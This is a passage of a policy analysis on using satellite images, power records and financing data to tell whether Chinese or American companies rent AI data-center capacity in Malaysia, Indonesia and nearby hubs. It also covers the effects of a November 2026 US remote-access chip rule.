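| | Oracle at Nongsa, Batam | DayOne Nusajaya, Johor | ByteDance through Aolani, Malaysia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Land clearing | July 2022 | June 2023 | Unknown |
| First buildings running | May 2025 | December 2024 or earlier | Unknown |
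| IT power | 72 MW | 473 MW | 60–75 MW |
| H100-equivalents | 84,000 | 584,000 | 82,000–91,000 |
| H100-equivalents per MW | about 1,170 | about 1,230 | about 1,210 (assumed) |
| How the user became known | Oracle's announcement, then the press | Press, then DayOne's prospectus; the users of particular halls are still unknown | Press |

An analyst couldn't tell from the first two columns which campus has an American tenant. Nusajaya is larger, but Oracle and OpenAI use even larger sites in Texas. Nusajaya's first buildings also went up in about half the time, but that probably has more to do with the builders, the land and Tenaga's fast-track scheme than with the customer's nationality. The computing per megawatt is similar because Epoch AI assumed similar chips.

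The two sites differ more in the power records, but only because Batam's grid is much smaller than peninsular Malaysia's. The difference would be reversed if ByteDance had rented on Batam and Oracle, an American company, had rented in Johor. At typical use, Oracle's campus would draw about 54 to 81 MW, or 7–11% of the record peak on the Batam and Bintan system. ByteDance's cluster would draw about as much, but this is less than half a percent of peninsular Malaysia's peak, too little to stand out in the national total.

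Johor's other American sites fit the same pattern. Fortune lists Microsoft, Alphabet and Oracle among the companies that have announced large investments in the state, alongside the Chinese operator GDS. Satellite images that Nikkei Asia obtained show how much the landscape changed between 2020 and 2024, but nobody could tell from the roofs of the new buildings which companies using them are American and which are Chinese. American companies don't always announce their tenancies either, as Google's use of its subsidiary Pearl Computing near Kuala Lumpur shows.

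### How often physical data helped

In the table, a site counts as located if outsiders could match the tenancy to a campus visible from above, and as sized if someone has published an estimate based on images or power records.

| Tenant and place | Reported or estimated size | How the tenant became known | Located | Sized | Tenant identified |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ByteDance, complex in Johor | Three buildings, over 15 hectares | Public launch, 2022 | Yes | No | No |
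| ByteDance, DayOne's campuses in Johor | 473 MW at Nusajaya, not all of it ByteDance's | Press from 2025, prospectus in 2026 | Yes | Yes | No |
| ByteDance, Bridge's Malaysian sites | Unknown | Press reports on a loan, 2026 | Probably | No | No |
| ByteDance, Aolani's Malaysian clusters | 5 MW of H100s, then 60–75 MW of B200s | Press, March 2026 | No | No | No |
| Alibaba, Digital Halo in Malaysia | Perhaps 30 MW | Press reports on a loan, 2026 | Probably | No | No |
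| Shanghai AI company, Indosat in Indonesia | 2,300 Blackwells, 4–5 MW | Press, 2025 | No | No | No |
| ByteDance, DayOne in Thailand | Unknown | Press, 2026 | No | No | No |
| Xiaohongshu, PaleBlueDot in South Korea (planned) | Perhaps 15–30 MW | Press reports on financing, 2026 | No | No | No |
| *For comparison:* Oracle, DayOne on Batam | 72 MW | Oracle's announcement, 2025 | Yes | Yes | No |

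Outsiders could probably locate four of the eight Chinese tenancies, and analysts have estimated the size of one. Neither images nor power records identified the tenant in any of these cases or in Oracle's. The count of four is generous, because announcements had usually made these campuses public before anyone studied the images.

Eight cases are too few to measure a success rate. Even if physical data could identify the tenant 31% of the time, a random sample of eight would contain no successes about one time in 20. These cases also aren't a random sample. ByteDance accounts for five of the eight, and reporters tend to find deals that are large enough to need many lenders or controversial enough for someone to leak. The list would probably miss a small Chinese company that rents 1 MW through a reseller, or any tenant that stays anonymous.

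One bias works in the other direction, because identifying a Chinese tenant from satellite images alone would have been news in itself. The absence of such a story is therefore somewhat more informative than the small sample suggests.

### After the November 2026 rule

As of early December 2026, the clearest effect of the US rule is on lending. Faisal, summarizing Bloomberg, reports delays, extra reviews or missing lenders for four loans totaling $7.8 billion. Loans to Bridge, Digital Halo and Aolani account for about $7.5 billion of that, and the $300 million Thai loan is probably the fourth. One bank decided not to join Digital Halo's loan, and five lenders were discussing pulling out of Aolani's $480 million loan. No borrower was reported to have lost its whole loan.

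Some of the slowdown began before BIS released the rule. By 13 November, three days before the release, bankers had told Teoh that about half of all financing for upcoming Malaysian data centers had stopped while they waited for clarity from Washington. They expected delays of up to six months. Singapore bankers later told Bloomberg that loans for AI chips could take six to twelve months longer. The pause is too recent to affect the annual totals much. AsiaOne reports that data-center borrowers in Asia Pacific raised $36.9 billion from January to 2 December, 45% more than in 2025.

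Indosat is also developing Zankore, an Indonesian AI cloud company, with Nokia and Nvidia. Banks agreed in September to lend Zankore up to $3.1 billion. They are now asking whether it can legally import its chips and rent them out remotely, and it hasn't drawn any of the money. Zankore planned to have about 200 MW running in the first half of 2027, according to w.media's *Indosat, Ooredoo, Nokia & NVIDIA partner to build 1GW AI factory*.

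Much less is public about licenses. AsiaOne reports that cloud companies are scrambling to apply and that data-center operators want to know who needs one. No approval or refusal for a site in the hubs seems to be public yet.

No major Chinese tenant seems to have left because of the remote-access rule either. DayOne is ending its contracts with Megaspeed's subsidiary, but because of the Entity List. Existing services have until 17 February 2027 to get a license, so tenants have little reason to hurry. Garcia Herrero expects the outcome to depend on talks between the United States and China before their trade truce ends on 10 January. ByteDance might wait to see whether the rule survives.

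Stalled financing could make satellite images less reliable. Loans to cloud companies like Aolani and Zankore mostly buy chips, while the building's operator usually pays for the halls and cooling. If only the operator has its money, a finished data center could have cooling towers on the roof but few servers inside. Epoch AI generally allows a few months between a building's completion and full operation. In 2027 that could be too optimistic for many sites in the five countries that now need licenses.

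Documentation of owners and users, on the other hand, may improve. Manoj Purush of the law firm Reed Smith told Reuters that lenders may ask for proof of a US license before releasing money for chips, and that operators may ask customers who will use the computing. The News International's *US chip curbs trigger bank scrutiny of Asia AI data centres* (2026) describes lenders as already demanding such proof. Faisal adds that if a foreign data center can't or won't disclose its ownership, the rule presumes that the exporter knows of a prohibited use. An operator with an anonymous owner could therefore lose its chip supply.

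The Malaysian government may also start collecting the missing information. The trade ministry is checking with customs whether anyone has re-exported imported chips, according to Teoh. AsiaOne's *Malaysia weighs law to monitor data centre operations, chips use* (2026) reports that the government is considering a law to monitor data centers and how they use advanced chips.

### What a sudden fall in power use would mean

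If a Chinese tenant has to stop using its chips in February, the site's electricity use should fall. Only about 300 of ByteDance's 36,000 B200s would fit under the threshold, so ByteDance would have to stop using nearly all of them unless the operator got a license or the chips ran a recommender system.

Someone with access to the site's meter could then see a drop of 45 to 84 MW, but the public probably couldn't. If the peninsula's other data centers grew by another 204 MW in the same quarter, Tenaga's total would still rise by at least 120 MW. On Batam, a similar drop should be visible even in the grid's total demand.

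The drop would show that less equipment was running. It wouldn't show why:

| What happened | What the site's meter would show | What could settle it |
|---|---|---|
| The tenant stopped, but the servers are still on | A fall to a steady, lower level | The operator's usage records |
| Someone switched the servers off or put them in storage | A fall to nearly zero for that hall | An inspection with serial numbers |
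| Someone shipped the chips to China or another hub | The same | Customs records and serial numbers |
| Another customer took over | A short dip, or none | The new contract |
| A training run ended, or engineers were doing maintenance | A fall, then a recovery | A few more weeks of readings |
| The site switched to its own generators | A fall in grid power while the cooling keeps running | Images of exhaust stacks and moving fans |

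Storing hardware and smuggling it have the same effect on a site's power readings, yet these are the two explanations an investigator would most want to distinguish. A sudden fall in power use is therefore a good reason to inspect a site quickly, before anyone can move the hardware, but it is weak evidence that anyone has moved it.

Comparing several sites would be more informative than reading one meter. Suppose that in late February power use fell by 40% at five sites with known Chinese tenants and by 2% at five sites with American ones. The rule would be the obvious explanation. If an unexplained site also lost 40% of its load that week, it would be much more likely to have a restricted Chinese user. The deadline may link tenants' power use to their nationality for a few weeks, though the two had no particular connection before the rule. Tenaga could run this comparison with its own meters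 if it knew enough of the tenants to form the two groups.

A site could have had a Chinese tenant even if its load stayed steady after 17 February. The operator might have a license, the chips might be used to recommend videos, the tenant might have carried on regardless, or an American company might have taken over the hall, as Zenlayer took over Megaspeed's space at Bridge.
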